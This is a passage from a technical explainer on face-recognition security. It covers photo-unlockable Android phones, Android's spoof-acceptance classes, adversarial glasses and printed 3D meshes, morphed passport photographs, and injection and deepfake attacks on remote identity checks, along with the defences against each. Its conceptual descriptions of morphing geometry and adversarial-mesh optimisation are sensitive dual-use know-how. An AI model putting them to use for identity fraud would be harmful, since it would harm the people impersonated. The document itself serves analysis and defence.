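The yearly changes also deserve little weight. Which? tests roughly 60 phones a year, so the improvement from 72% to 63% amounts to five or six phones and depends on which phones the testers picked. But the problem clearly persists. The OnePlus phones in the earlier Dutch test could not be unlocked with a photograph, but Which? now lists six OnePlus models that can.

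All the iPhones passed, as did Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 and some "Pro" models from Honor. Samsung's Galaxy S26 series passed too, after the S25 series failed. Some expensive phones failed the Dutch test, including a €1,300 Oppo and the €1,250 Samsung S25 Ultra.

### What a thief gains

The attacker needs both the phone and a picture of its owner. The people best placed to get both are often people the owner knows, such as a partner, housemate or colleague. A pickpocket has the phone but may not know whose it is.

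Speight points out that once the phone is unlocked, the thief can read messages, look through photographs (which may include pictures of documents) and send email from the owner's account. Email matters most because other services use it to send password resets. Google Wallet, the payment app on many Android phones, also shows where the owner has shopped and the last four digits of their cards.

Spending the owner's money is harder, because Google Wallet and most British banking apps don't accept weak face unlock and ask for a fingerprint or PIN instead. When Which? published its first results, it noted that British users could make contactless payments of up to £45 without unlocking the phone, so the photograph made no difference for small sums.

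Manufacturers mostly reply that face unlock is meant for convenience. Motorola recommends a PIN, password or pattern for better protection, and notes that its phones require one after a restart or four idle hours. Honor says that flat-image systems have technical limits and refers customers who want more security to its Pro models. OnePlus says it already requires users to read a warning before they can switch the feature on. The warning says that an object or a similar-looking person might fool the camera "in rare cases", although the attack worked easily in the laboratory.

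Warnings vary a great deal between brands. Which? calls a warning adequate if it appears prominently during setup and says explicitly that a photograph or a lookalike might open the phone. Xiaomi gave an adequate warning on 26 vulnerable models. Which? judged that 27 vulnerable models from Motorola and OnePlus combined had no adequate warning. Sandra Molenaar, director of the Dutch association, doesn't think warnings are enough and wants phones to have either good face recognition or none.

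The manufacturers' position has some merit, because someone who would otherwise use a short PIN or no lock may be better off with even a weak face check. Apple's *Biometric security* notes that people often unlock a device more than a hundred times a day, and that a quick biometric check lets them keep a strong passcode without typing it each time. But face unlock adds another way into the phone. If the owner already uses a good PIN or a fingerprint, turning on a face check that accepts photographs makes the phone easier for others to open, so Which? tells owners of the affected models to turn it off.

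### Flat images and depth

Most Android phones use the ordinary front camera, which takes a flat colour picture. A printed portrait looks nearly the same as the owner's face in such a picture, so the phone depends on a liveness check to tell them apart. On the phones that failed, this check was too weak or missing.

Recent Pixels show that a flat camera can be good enough for face unlock. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports that the Pixel 8 Pro's face unlock is secure enough for payments, even though it uses conventional imaging without infrared. Pixel 7 users who had unlocked the phone with their face still had to authenticate again to pay. Google made the change with new algorithms and a new chip, so the lack of a depth sensor alone doesn't explain weaker face unlock on other manufacturers' phones. Low light and sunglasses still prevent recognition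 on the Pixel 8 Pro, and Biometric Update found no published figure for how often the phone accepts a false face.

Apple's Face ID measures the shape of the face as well as its appearance. The phone first checks that the eyes are open and directed at the device, then projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face. Each dot's position in the camera's view depends on how far away the surface is, so the phone can compute a depth map. It also takes an infrared picture. A neural network turns both into a template and compares it with the stored ones. Even a high-quality printed photograph has the wrong depth map.

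The camera also randomizes the order of its flat images and depth captures and projects a device-specific pattern, which makes a recording hard to replay. It signs the data before sending them to an isolated part of the hardware, which makes it harder for an attacker to inject fake data. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes an additional neural network that Apple trained to spot photographs and masks.

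Without the attention check, anyone could unlock a phone by pointing it at its sleeping owner, since depth sensing can't rule out a real face. MacRumors' *Researchers Demonstrated Method for Bypassing Face ID on an 'Unconscious' Victim's iPhone* (2019) describes how researchers defeated the check by placing modified glasses on the owner's face. The attacker has to do this without waking the owner, and MacRumors knew of no second team that had confirmed the method. Face ID also switches the check off when the owner uses VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader for blind people, and then doesn't require open eyes unless the owner turns the check back on.

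### One in a million strangers

Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the false match rate, the probability that a random person could unlock someone's iPhone with their face, at less than one in 1,000,000. At one in a million, a thief who tried his own face on 10,000 stolen iPhones would have about a 1% chance of unlocking at least one. Face ID also requires the passcode after five failed attempts.

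Like any false match rate, the figure doesn't measure resistance to deliberate attacks, so a phone could reject every stranger in a city and still unlock for a photograph of its owner. Mohan (2018), in *Better Biometrics in Android P*, makes the same criticism of Android's equivalent, the false acceptance rate.

It is easy to confuse how often a phone unlocks for a random person with how often a photograph fools it. The consumer group Which? cited a voluntary European standard under which flat-image face recognition must not be fooled more than once in 50,000 times, and suggested that the phones it had unlocked with photographs might exceed that limit. Android's rules set the same limit on false acceptance, which concerns random people. If the European limit also refers to random people, a phone can meet it and still unlock every time for a photograph of its owner.

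Apple says Face ID is more likely to unlock a phone for the wrong person, even one who isn't trying to fool it, among twins, siblings who look like the owner, and children under 13, whose facial features may not have fully developed. The probability rises further for all of these groups if the owner lets Face ID work with a face mask, because the phone then has less of the face to compare. Apple gives no numbers for these groups and recommends a passcode to anyone who is concerned. Siblings who live with the owner also have more opportunities than most people to try the phone.

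The one-in-a-million figure also assumes a single enrolled appearance. Enrolling a second gives a stranger another set of templates to match, which could as much as double the probability of a false match.

Face ID also adjusts its templates over time. If a face narrowly fails and the user then enters the passcode, the phone captures that face again and adds it to the stored data for a limited number of matches. This helps it recognize the user after changes such as a new beard. In principle, a similar-looking relative who knows the passcode could add their own face this way, though the passcode already lets them unlock the phone.

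### Android's three classes

Google uses a second measure, the spoof acceptance rate, to account for the difference between strangers and attackers. The rate is the share of presentation attacks that a device accepts in a test. Android's Compatibility Definition Document, which phone makers must follow for their devices to count as Android-compatible, uses it to sort fingerprint and face sensors into three classes. The limits below are for Android 17.

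| | Class 1 ("convenience") | Class 2 ("weak") | Class 3 ("strong") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall spoof acceptance | at most 30% | at most 20% | at most 7% |
| Level A false faces | at most 30% | at most 20% | at most 7% |
| Level B false faces | at most 40% | at most 30% | at most 20% |
| May open the lock screen | yes | yes | yes |
| Available to other apps | no | yes, if the app accepts it | yes |
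| May release cryptographic keys to apps | no | no | yes |
| PIN or password required at least every | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |

Level B false faces generally take more effort to make than level A ones. Every class allows each type of false face to succeed at most 40% of the time. Google "strongly recommends" tighter limits of 30%, 20% and 7% per type.

All three classes must keep the false acceptance rate for strangers below 0.002%, or one in 50,000. The classes differ in how they handle attackers. Classes 2 and 3, but not Class 1, must also do the matching in an isolated environment, so that somebody who has taken over the operating system can't inject a false face.

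Phones with a Class 1 or 2 sensor must ask for the PIN, password, pattern or a Class 3 scan after three failed attempts or four idle hours. Class 3 sensors are exempt from both rules, but the phone must ask for the PIN after at most twenty failed attempts. Google recommends, but doesn't require, a pause of at least 30 seconds after five failures.

The 7% limit came from fingerprint sensors. Mohan explains that most of them accepted about 7% of spoofs in 2018, which made the figure a reasonable starting point for other biometrics, and that Google might lower it as sensors improved. Critics quoted by Biometric Update think a "strong" biometric should accept closer to 1%. One of them, Jay Meier of FaceTec, calls the specification "laughably bad". Meier has a commercial interest, because FaceTec sells face verification software that competes with what is built into phones, but it is fair to ask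 why the limit hasn't changed in eight years.

### What a spoof rate of 7% means

Android's test instructions, in a version from July 2024, begin with a calibration phase. For each type of false face, testers look for the position in which it works best. They then enrol at least ten people and make at least ten attempts against each. The spoof acceptance rate is

$$\text{SAR} = \frac{S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_E}{E \times U},$$

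where $E$ is the number of enrolled people, $U$ the number of attempts against each, and $S_i$ the number of successful attempts against person $i$. With ten people and ten attempts each, there are 100 attempts in all, and seven successes give a rate of 7%.

A thief is not limited to one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.07 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

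$$1 - (1 - 0.07)^5 \approx 0.30.$$

On these assumptions, a well-prepared attacker would unlock a phone that just qualifies for the strongest class about 30% of the time. With a limit of 1%, the chance would be about 5%. For a Class 1 phone at the 30% limit, the attacker would have about a 66% chance of unlocking it within the three attempts allowed before the PIN is required.

In practice, attempts on one phone are not independent, because they involve the same owner, picture and detector. Suppose all seven successes in the test came from one of the ten people. Five attempts would then almost certainly open that person's phone and never anyone else's. The average chance across the ten owners would be about 10% instead of 30%, but that one owner would be much worse off, and the published rate would be 7% in both cases. This is why Google tells testers to calibrate with people of different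 genders, ages and ethnicities.

An attacker who changes the angle or the light between attempts could do better than one who repeats the same failed attempt. The calibration phase partly accounts for this, because the testers have already found the best position.

The rate is also uncertain. Seven successes in the minimum of 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, even if the attempts are independent. Google recommends more testing, to reach a margin of error of five percentage points, which takes about 32 hours with ten people. With that margin, a measured 7% means a true rate between 2% and 12%, and a 10% to 47% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts.

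### How phones that a photograph opens can still ship

Google's rules permit much of what the consumer organisations found. According to Android's *Biometrics*, all three classes may open the lock screen. Fairphone told Which? that its face unlock is Class 1, and Nokia had said the same about its affected phones. A Class 1 phone is allowed to accept one type of photograph up to 40% of the time. At that rate, ten independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of at least one success. A phone can therefore meet Google's limits and still fail a consumer test.

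The Class 1 limits cover phones that a photograph opens occasionally. In its first results, Which? described phones that photographs fooled "easily and repeatedly", and a phone that a photograph opens nearly every time exceeds even those limits. Older rules may explain some of these cases, because Which? described Class 1 at the time as a spoof rate of 20% or more, with no upper limit. But the 2024 test instructions already include an upper limit, and 63% of phones still failed in 2025.

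Enforcement is probably the larger part of the answer. Google told Which? that manufacturers alone choose the class of their sensors and are responsible for meeting the requirements. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats* adds that Android devices need independent testing of their spoof acceptance rate. Both statements can be true, but a buyer who sees neither the class nor the measured rate can't tell a phone that accepts 35% of photographs from one that accepts 90%.

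Two laboratories can also get different results from the same phone model. Nokia said its own tests with printed pictures found no problem on models that Which? had unlocked. The angle of the picture, the light and the person in the photograph all affect the result, and a manufacturer whose testers don't search properly for the position most likely to fool the phone will measure a lower rate of successful unlocks.

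If the spoof rate is above 7%, Google requires manufacturers to disclose that face unlock may be less secure than a PIN and to list the risks clearly. It only recommends that they disclose the class. Which? and some manufacturers evidently disagree about what counts as a clear warning. When it published its first results, Which? noted that no law held manufacturers to account for the quality of phone biometrics.

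### Masks and model heads

Depth cameras stop flat pictures, so attackers turned to three-dimensional fakes. Sophos reports that within days of the launch of the iPhone X, the first phone with Face ID, researchers claimed to have fooled it with a realistic mask. Sophos also mentions model heads that unlocked even quite expensive Android phones but not iPhones.

These results are old and are weak evidence about phones on sale now. Apple can improve its spoof detection through software updates, and the network it describes today is meant to resist masks as well as photographs. Masks and model heads are also copies of the victim's face, which is the kind of attack Google's spoof test measures. An attacker has to make each one for a specific person and needs enough information about that person's features to do so.

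### Patterned glasses on phones

According to the Android test instructions, the test measures resistance "primarily against facsimiles of the target user's face" and does not address attacks that use lights or patterns. Google adds that nobody had yet shown such attacks to work against depth-based systems, but that nothing in principle prevents it, and promises to revise the test if someone does. A phone's class therefore doesn't show how it would fare against optimised patterns such as the adversarial eyeglasses that earlier researchers wore in front of laboratory systems.

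RealAI, a Chinese company that grew out of Tsinghua University, claimed in 2021 to have tested such glasses on real phones. Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, reports that the company's team computed a pattern from a photograph of the phone's owner and wore it on a pair of glasses frames. The glasses unlocked 19 Android phones within 15 minutes but failed to unlock the 20th phone, an iPhone 11. The Android phones came from the five leading Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to a month-old flagship.

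If the claim is right, it fills the gap in the eyeglass research, which had not shown worn impersonation against an unknown commercial model. But the numbers are RealAI's own, and Kang reports no comparison with an ordinary print. A plain photograph opened 38% of phones in the earlier Dutch test and 64% in the later Which? tests, so some of the 19 phones would probably have opened without any optimisation. A printed pattern around the eyes may also have worked partly because it resembled the owner. Kang also doesn't say how many attempts each phone took. The result is good evidence that many Android phones of the time were easy to fool, but weaker evidence that the adversarial pattern was responsible.

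### Printed meshes on phones with depth cameras

In a later paper, *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed partial masks that cover the eyes and nose, and tested them on two phones with depth cameras and two access control systems with both depth and infrared cameras. Two of the researchers were interns at RealAI during the work, so the experiment isn't an independent check of the company's claim.

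The meshes rely on transfer from a published network $f$. The attacker looks for the mesh $M$ (a three-dimensional surface with colours) that maximises

$$\cos\big(f(x_M),\, f(v)\big),$$

where $x_M$ is a computed picture of her wearing the mesh and $v$ is a photograph of the victim. This is simply the similarity score between the two.

Moving each point of the surface separately gives the optimiser tens of thousands of numbers to adjust. It then tends to exploit quirks of the one network it is run against, and the result works poorly on others. Yang and colleagues used a statistical model that describes any face as an average face plus a weighted mixture of typical variations in shape and colour. The optimiser changes only the weights, so its output still looks like part of a face.

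That restriction made the attack more successful. In digital tests against a commercial recognition service, meshes made this way succeeded for 87% to 89% of attacker-victim pairs, depending on which published network the team had used. Meshes optimised point by point succeeded for 71% to 75%, and the best flat patterns for 36% to 43%.

Volunteers then wore printed meshes in front of the four complete systems, each with its own spoof detection. The attack succeeded for 23 of 50 pairs on one system, and for 6, 7 and 3 of 10 pairs on the others. On the first system, spoof detection helped but stopped only ten of the 33 pairs that the recogniser accepted.

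Yang and colleagues did not name the manufacturers or say which of the four systems were the phones. The one with 50 pairs accepted victims' data in batches and displayed similarity scores, which sounds more like an access control system than a phone. In any case, the success rate on each phone was between 30% and 70%. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. Because the phones are unnamed, outsiders can't check whether their manufacturers have since fixed the problem.

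These meshes are partly copies of the victim's features and partly optimised patterns. The optimiser starts from those features, which in a digital test raised success against the commercial service to 85%, compared with 45% from a random start. The published tests in which an attacker wore a mesh against the recognition services compare it with the attacker's bare face, not with a plain replica of the victim's eyes and nose, so it is again uncertain how much the optimisation contributed. This hardly matters to a phone's owner, since the attacker passes either way, but it matters to engineers. Better detection of printed surfaces would stop both a replica and a mesh, whereas a more robust recogniser would stop only the part of the attack that depends on optimisation.

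The study gives some reason to doubt that a depth camera is enough to prevent spoofing, since a printed mesh has real depth and both phones had cameras to measure it. The study does not show that Face ID is vulnerable, because the phones might have been any models with depth sensing. A year later, the test instructions still included Google's statement that pattern attacks had not been shown to work on depth-based systems, although it is debatable whether the meshes count as patterns or facsimiles.

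Engineers train spoof detectors on false faces that already exist, so new kinds are harder to detect. *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025), a review of attacks and defences on smartphones, lists resistance to unseen and AI-generated false faces among the unsolved problems. It also calls for standard tests outside controlled laboratory conditions. Until such tests exist, the limit on failed attempts is the more dependable protection because it applies to photographs, masks and meshes, though it helps less if the phone opens at the first attempt.

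## Identity checks fooled by morphed photographs and injected video

A phone takes its own reference picture when the owner sets up face unlock, but a passport check compares the traveller with a photograph that, in many countries, the applicant supplied. An attacker can therefore falsify either that photograph or the live picture of the traveller. Morphing blends two people's faces into one passport photograph that matches both of them. An injection attack replaces the live picture by sending the software an image that did not come from its camera.

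### One passport for two people

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the attack through a story about a man wanted by the police who wants to take a flight but would be arrested if he used his own passport, so he calls a friend. The University of Bologna's *Face Morphing* explains how the friend, who has no criminal record, can apply for a passport with a photograph that blends both faces. If the photograph looks enough like the friend, the official accepts it. The wanted man then takes the passport to an automated border gate, which compares his face with the blended photograph stored in the chip.

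The state issued this passport, so checks for forged paper or a tampered chip find nothing wrong. NIST's guidance for passport offices and border agencies, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), calls it a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document.

People are poor at spotting these blends. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes a study, presented by David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde, in which untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of equal blends of two faces as a match for the fraudster. Explaining morphs to them improved the result by only 10 percent, and other studies found that people who check faces for a living do no better. Ngan and Grother expect an alert official to notice a blend of a man and a woman, but blends of two people of the same sex,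 similar age and same race are much harder to spot, and blends of siblings are harder still.

### The template halfway between two faces

A matcher accepts the blend for both people if the blend's template is close enough to each of theirs. Suppose that all templates have length 1 and that the two people look nothing alike, so that their templates $a$ and $b$ are at right angles and have a cosine similarity of 0. The template halfway between them is

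$$m = \frac{a+b}{\|a+b\|}.$$

With two numbers instead of 512, $a$ could be (1, 0) and $b$ (0, 1), which makes $m$ about (0.71, 0.71). Its similarity to each person is 0.71. With a threshold of 0.4, both pass easily. For any two people the similarity is

$$a \cdot m = b \cdot m = \sqrt{\frac{1 + a \cdot b}{2}},$$

so an accomplice who already scores 0.3 against the criminal raises it to 0.81. Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021), in *Worst-Case Morphs*, define the worst case as the template whose lower similarity to the two people is as high as possible. When a matcher compares angles, that is the halfway template.

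The 0.71 applies only if the traveller's face at the gate produces exactly the same template as her photograph in the blend. *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (2019) uses the same idealised case as a reference. At a real gate, the traveller is older, tired or badly lit. Suppose her gate picture scores $s$ against her own clean photograph and 0 against her accomplice's. Her score against the blend is then $s/\sqrt{2}$, or about $0.71s$. If $s = 0.7$, she scores 0.49 and passes. If $s = 0.5$, she scores 0.35 and the gate rejects her, although it would have accepted her with a passport containing her own clean photograph.

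All this assumes that blending two photographs produces a template near the halfway point between theirs, but the network is not linear, so the blend's template could be far from it. Kelly and her co-authors tested the assumption on 506 pairs of similar-looking people and three matchers, with thresholds that kept the false match rate below 0.1%. They compared ordinary blends with images that a network had optimised to reach the halfway template of one matcher, MobileFaceNet. The table shows how often an image matched both people.

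| Matcher | Ordinary blends | Images optimised for MobileFaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet | 97.3% | 100% |
| ArcFace | 85.4% | 61.1% |
| VGG16 | 63.0% | 43.1% |

A template at the exact halfway point would have matched both people every time on all three matchers. Ordinary blends therefore come close enough to work on most similar-looking pairs, though less reliably on VGG16. The optimised images do better on the matcher they target and worse on the others, much as the eyeglass patterns transferred poorly between networks. Kelly and colleagues trained the network to make these images look like only one of the two people, which is an advantage for a fraudster.

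An ordinary blend doesn't have to be even either. Uwe Seidel of the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, says that 30% of another person's facial features can be enough for a match, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*. Geometry makes this plausible. Suppose a template is 70% accomplice and 30% criminal before rescaling. If the two people's own templates are at right angles, the blend scores 0.92 against the accomplice and 0.39 against the criminal, just under the threshold of 0.4. If their templates already score 0.2 against each other, the criminal's score rises to 0.54. The passport official still sees a photograph that mostly shows the person at the counter.

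### Why a more accurate matcher may not help

Better face recognition has so far not solved the problem of morphs. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* summarises results for five leading developers that Mei Ngan of NIST presented at a workshop in 2026. Over seven years, their algorithms had become much less likely to reject two photos of the same person, but their resistance to morphs had improved little, if at all.

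*TetraLoss* (2024) describes a "morphing attack paradox", in which matchers become more vulnerable as they become more accurate. The arithmetic above suggests that this happens because a better matcher gives two pictures of the same person a higher score, despite differences in age and lighting, which also raises the score against a blend. If $s$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the gate rejects fewer honest travellers, but the score against a blend rises from 0.35 to 0.49.

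Training also can't fix this by pushing strangers' templates further apart. The sum of $n$ templates of length 1 has a squared length of $n + n(n-1)\bar{c}$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average similarity between two different people. A squared length can't be negative, so $\bar{c}$ can't be lower than $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.001 for a thousand people. On average, then, strangers' templates can be at most slightly more than a right angle apart, and a criminal can pick an accomplice whose template is closer than that.

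The paradox is a tendency with exceptions. *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) supports it, mainly by comparing FaceNet with a less accurate network, VGG-Face. But in one of the paper's tests, FaceNet accepted 83.3% of the blends made by one method and ArcFace accepted only 59.8%, a gap that is hard to explain by accuracy alone.

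If pictures of the same person nearly always scored above 0.9, an operator could set the threshold at 0.75, and halfway blends of unrelated people would fail. Telling identical twins apart requires that kind of strictness, which is probably why NIST hopes that the morphing problem "may naturally go away" if developers concentrate on twins. *TetraLoss* addresses the problem more directly by training on morphs to adjust an existing matcher's templates. NIST now tests matchers built to resist morphs alongside ordinary ones.

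### Known cases

*Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2022) cites a Slovenian police report of more than 40 morphing cases at Ljubljana airport within twelve months. Albanian citizens were applying for Slovenian passports through a scheme sold as a professional service, with a travel route through Vienna and Warsaw to Canada. Ngan and Grother cite a 2018 case in which activists got a photomontage into a passport to make a political point.

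Nobody knows how many morphed passports are in use. Christoph Busch, who has worked on the problem for years, calls the question "impossible to answer". In a survey at a conference organised by NIST, 10 of 112 respondents said they had seen more than 200 morphing incidents in 2024, and another six said they had seen at least 50. If none of these incidents overlapped, they would total more than 2,300 in a year. But several respondents may have counted the same cases, and people who attend a biometrics conference are more likely than most to have encountered morphing.

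The number of morphed photographs an agency detects depends mostly on how hard it looks for them. According to Ngan and Grother, the known cases were found through traditional border and immigration work, and the true number is hard to estimate without a technical means of detection. An agency that has never found a morph may just lack a way to detect them.

### Detecting a blend

Detectors work in two ways. A single-image detector searches only the suspect photograph for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or smudges around the iris and nostrils. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with a trusted picture of the person, usually from a camera at the border. NIST has tested both kinds since 2018 on pictures the developers have never seen.

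A morph detector's false alarm rate is the share of genuine photographs it flags, and its miss rate is the share of morphs it lets through. The 2020 figures come from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020), and the later ones from NIST's announcement of its guidance and Ngan's workshop talk.

| Detector | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image, 2020, nearly all results | 1% | above 88% |
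| Differential, 2020, best algorithm | 10% | 16% or less |
| Single-image, 2025, best case, familiar morphing software | 1% | as low as 0% |
| Differential, 2026, a leading algorithm | 1% | about 28% |

The third row applies only if the developers trained the detector on examples from the software that made the morph. With unfamiliar software, single-image detectors can catch well below 40% of morphs. A criminal who knows this will pick a new or obscure method, so the lower figure is a better estimate of how detectors perform against a deliberate attack. In tests by Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the morphs that were hardest to detect came from diffusion models, the newest generation of image-generating networks.

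Many countries accept paper photographs, which makes morphs even harder to detect. In the 2020 tests, one algorithm did well on a set of digital morphs, but its miss rate rose by 49% after NIST printed and scanned the same pictures. Most of the other algorithms flagged nearly every scanned photograph, including those that had not been morphed.

Differential detectors hold up better against new morphing software because they mostly compare identities, and a morph contains part of another person's face, whatever software made it. In the best cases they catch between 72% and 90% of morphs. They are less reliable with old photographs because faces age. A similarity score that is too low for the same person and too high for a stranger may indicate a morph, but a ten-year-old passport photograph, an injury or plastic surgery can produce the same score. *Face Re-morphing* (2026) instead blends the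 suspect photograph again, this time with the live picture, and measures how much the similarity changes. The change was in the same direction across several morphing methods and matchers. Simple geometry would predict a similar change for an old but genuine photograph, so such a method must be shown to work on those photographs.

When morphs are rare, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate flags far more honest applicants than morphs. Suppose a passport office receives 10,000 applications a day, one of which contains a morph, and its detector performs like the one in the last row. Over 100 days, the detector would catch 72 of the 100 morphs and flag about 10,000 honest people, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be real. NIST's results page, *FATE MORPH*, ranks detectors at a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%. At that rate, the detector would still flag about 30 honest people a day,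 and it would miss more morphs.

Ngan and Grother therefore advise agencies to set the threshold according to how many cases their staff can investigate. At border gates, a morph detector's false alarms add to the honest travellers the matcher already turns away. If the matcher wrongly rejects 2% and the detector another 1%, nearly 3% have to see a human officer. Ngan and Grother suggest making the matcher slightly less strict to compensate, but concede that this may let in more impostors. Gates could also skip the morph check for passports from countries that take the photographs themselves.

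When the detector flags a photograph, an officer has to check whether it is right. The officer can look for a scar or mole that appears in only one picture, compare the ears, or check the fingerprints if the passport's chip holds them. At renewal, the office can also search the new photograph against its database. A genuine photograph should match the applicant's earlier pictures with very high scores, while a morph tends to match one or both of the people in it with high but lower scores. Many passport offices already have a system that can run this search.

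Ngan thinks the best detectors are now close to being useful, and suggests first running them in the background and investigating afterwards whether the flagged pictures were morphs. This would avoid delaying honest travellers and give agencies their first decent estimate of how common morphs are. Busch told Science Norway that a company was already building a detector into border gates, but the company's name and the location were business secrets, so outsiders can't check how well it performs.

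### Taking the photograph at the office

Agencies do not need a morph detector if applicants cannot submit their own photographs. Ngan and Grother consider this approach, known as trusted capture, one of the most effective defences. Its safest form is a live photograph taken in front of a trained official. The official sees the applicant, and the picture goes straight to the agency. An unattended photo booth can replace the official, but it needs a liveness check because otherwise someone could hold up a tablet showing a morph. Busch has also proposed that photo studios digitally sign the pictures they take.

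Germany has gone furthest among the countries whose arrangements are described in detail. Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks* reports a law requiring applicants to have their picture taken at the passport office or by a photographer who submits it digitally. The requirement took effect in May 2025, according to Biometric Update. The state-owned printer Bundesdruckerei has installed capture devices at about 5,500 locations. In August 2025, local offices took roughly half of the pictures on site, and the rest arrived from digital cameras, scanners or the cloud. Whether the pictures from those other sources can be trusted depends on the photographer and the connection.

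The devices must stay within sight of staff, so many offices couldn't put them in the lobbies and waiting rooms where there was space. One supplier of such equipment also has customers and projects in Sweden, Switzerland, Lithuania and Estonia, and another developed its system in Denmark. A sale doesn't mean the country requires live photographs, however. Kelly and colleagues noted in 2021 that applicants in Ireland and Estonia could upload their own photographs.

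Even a complete switch takes a long time to work. Many countries issue passports for ten years, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. A ten-year passport issued in April 2025, the month before the German rule took effect, is valid until 2035. German border gates also have to accept passports from countries where applicants still bring their own photograph.

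### Images that bypass the camera

Banks, visa offices and other services increasingly check identity remotely. An app photographs the document and the applicant's face, a liveness check tests whether a living person is present, and a matcher compares the face with the photo on the document. The app runs on the applicant's phone, so the service doesn't control the camera.

In an injection attack, the liveness check examines images chosen by the attacker. A recording of the victim shows real skin and blinking, so the check may correctly classify the images as showing a living person. It fails because its design relies on the assumption that the phone is capturing those images at that moment.

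Attackers can also inject a deepfake, a synthetic video that shows one person's face making another person's movements. Deepfakes and injection can each occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. A deepfake played on a monitor in front of a phone is a presentation attack, and a good check can find the traces the monitor leaves. A check that looks for screens would miss an injected deepfake, which involves no monitor. A detector trained to recognise synthetic faces would miss an injected recording of a real face.

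Real attacks range from crude to fairly skilled. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Prince describes attacks that the Australian Department of Home Affairs has found in its app for electronic travel authorities, a type of visa that people apply for on their own phones. In the simplest attacks, people photographed a picture on a monitor. Reflections, interference patterns from the screen's pixels, and in some cases visible computer icons revealed the monitor. In most cases the department suspects travel or immigration agents, who were applying for paying customers without the traveller present.

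Some agents appear to have placed their own photograph over the one in a passport that had no readable chip, then shown the app their own face. Neither the liveness check nor the matcher could detect the fraud, because a living person was present and their face matched the picture. A readable chip would have helped, because the app can read the photograph stored in it instead of relying on the printed page.

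The most sophisticated applications came from emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer, so the pictures were probably injected without using a phone camera. They also showed signs of morphing, as the travellers' faces seemed to have been merged into the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. Prince suspects this helped the pictures both match the passports and meet the app's quality requirements. He also sees signs of generative AI but can't confirm it because the department doesn't have the original pictures.

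The yellow shirt appeared repeatedly, as did the same thin metal glasses without lower rims. A check that processes each application separately can't detect this repetition. The department also has people review the riskier applicants and a sample of the others. Prince gives no totals, so his examples show which attacks occur but not how often, and they exclude attacks that nobody noticed.

### What liveness tests leave out

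A certificate for a liveness product usually covers presentation attacks. The international standard for testing them, ISO/IEC 30107, includes photographs, screens, masks, prosthetics and make-up. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication, sorts these attacks into three levels, from a printed photograph up to a silicone mask. Android's spoof test for phones also covers false faces in front of the lens. A product can stop all these attacks and still accept an injected video, because the tests don't include attempts to bypass the camera.

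Separate standards for the other two problems came later. ISO/IEC 20059, published in 2025, sets out how to measure a matcher's resistance to morphs. One of its metrics counts how many pictures of the two people match a morph, and on how many systems. A morph that works with many pictures on many systems is the most dangerous, since a criminal doesn't know which matcher the border will use.

*Biometric Standards Update* (Grother, 2025) lists a joint working group on injection attacks from the two ISO/IEC committees for computer security and biometrics. It dates the group's work from 2025, when the presentation attack standard was already in routine use. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor whether a quoted test result covers presentation attacks or injection attacks. Some attacks also fall under more than one test. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used reflected faces to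 get past liveness checks and morph detectors at once.

### What the remedies cost honest applicants

Device attestation is the most direct defence against injection. The phone's hardware signs a statement that the app is unmodified and running on a real phone, and the service refuses anyone whose device can't supply that statement. An emulator has no genuine hardware key, so attestation should have stopped the Australian emulator cases. It doesn't detect a face shown on a monitor in front of a real phone, so the service still needs a liveness check. Attestation also causes the service to turn away people with old or modified phones, even though their faces match.

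In a challenge-response check, the app gives the user an unpredictable instruction, such as to turn their head in a random direction. An earlier recording won't contain the right movement. A deepfake that follows the attacker's movements in real time might reproduce it, so the challenge mainly raises the skill an attacker needs. People who can't see the instruction or make the movement need another way to verify their identity. Apple makes a similar compromise by dropping Face ID's attention check for blind users.

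Using several of these checks can increase the share of honest applicants who are wrongly rejected. If a service uses three checks that each wrongly reject 2% of honest applicants, and the errors are independent, 5.9% of those applicants will fail at least one. Letting people try again helps if the cause was a passing shadow but not if it was an old phone, and it also gives attackers more attempts.

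Ngan and Grother suggest sending applicants who fail repeatedly to an office where staff take the photograph. This defeats injection, because the camera belongs to the agency, and it lets the service run a strict check without permanently rejecting honest people. But a stricter check sends more honest people to the office. If it catches eight fraudsters and flags 3% of 10,000 honest applicants, 300 honest people have to make the trip. The trip takes an afternoon for someone in a town with a passport office. The guidance assumes that offices are easy to reach, which is often untrue for visa applicants, whose nearest office may be in another country.

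## Photo tagging, web face search and the attempt to cloak one's pictures

Most people with photographs online worry that a stranger's software will recognise them correctly, unlike a fraudster at an identity check, who wants the software to accept him as somebody else. Some people alter their pictures before posting them to prevent recognition, so the person who fools the system is often the one in the picture.

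### Facebook's tag suggestions

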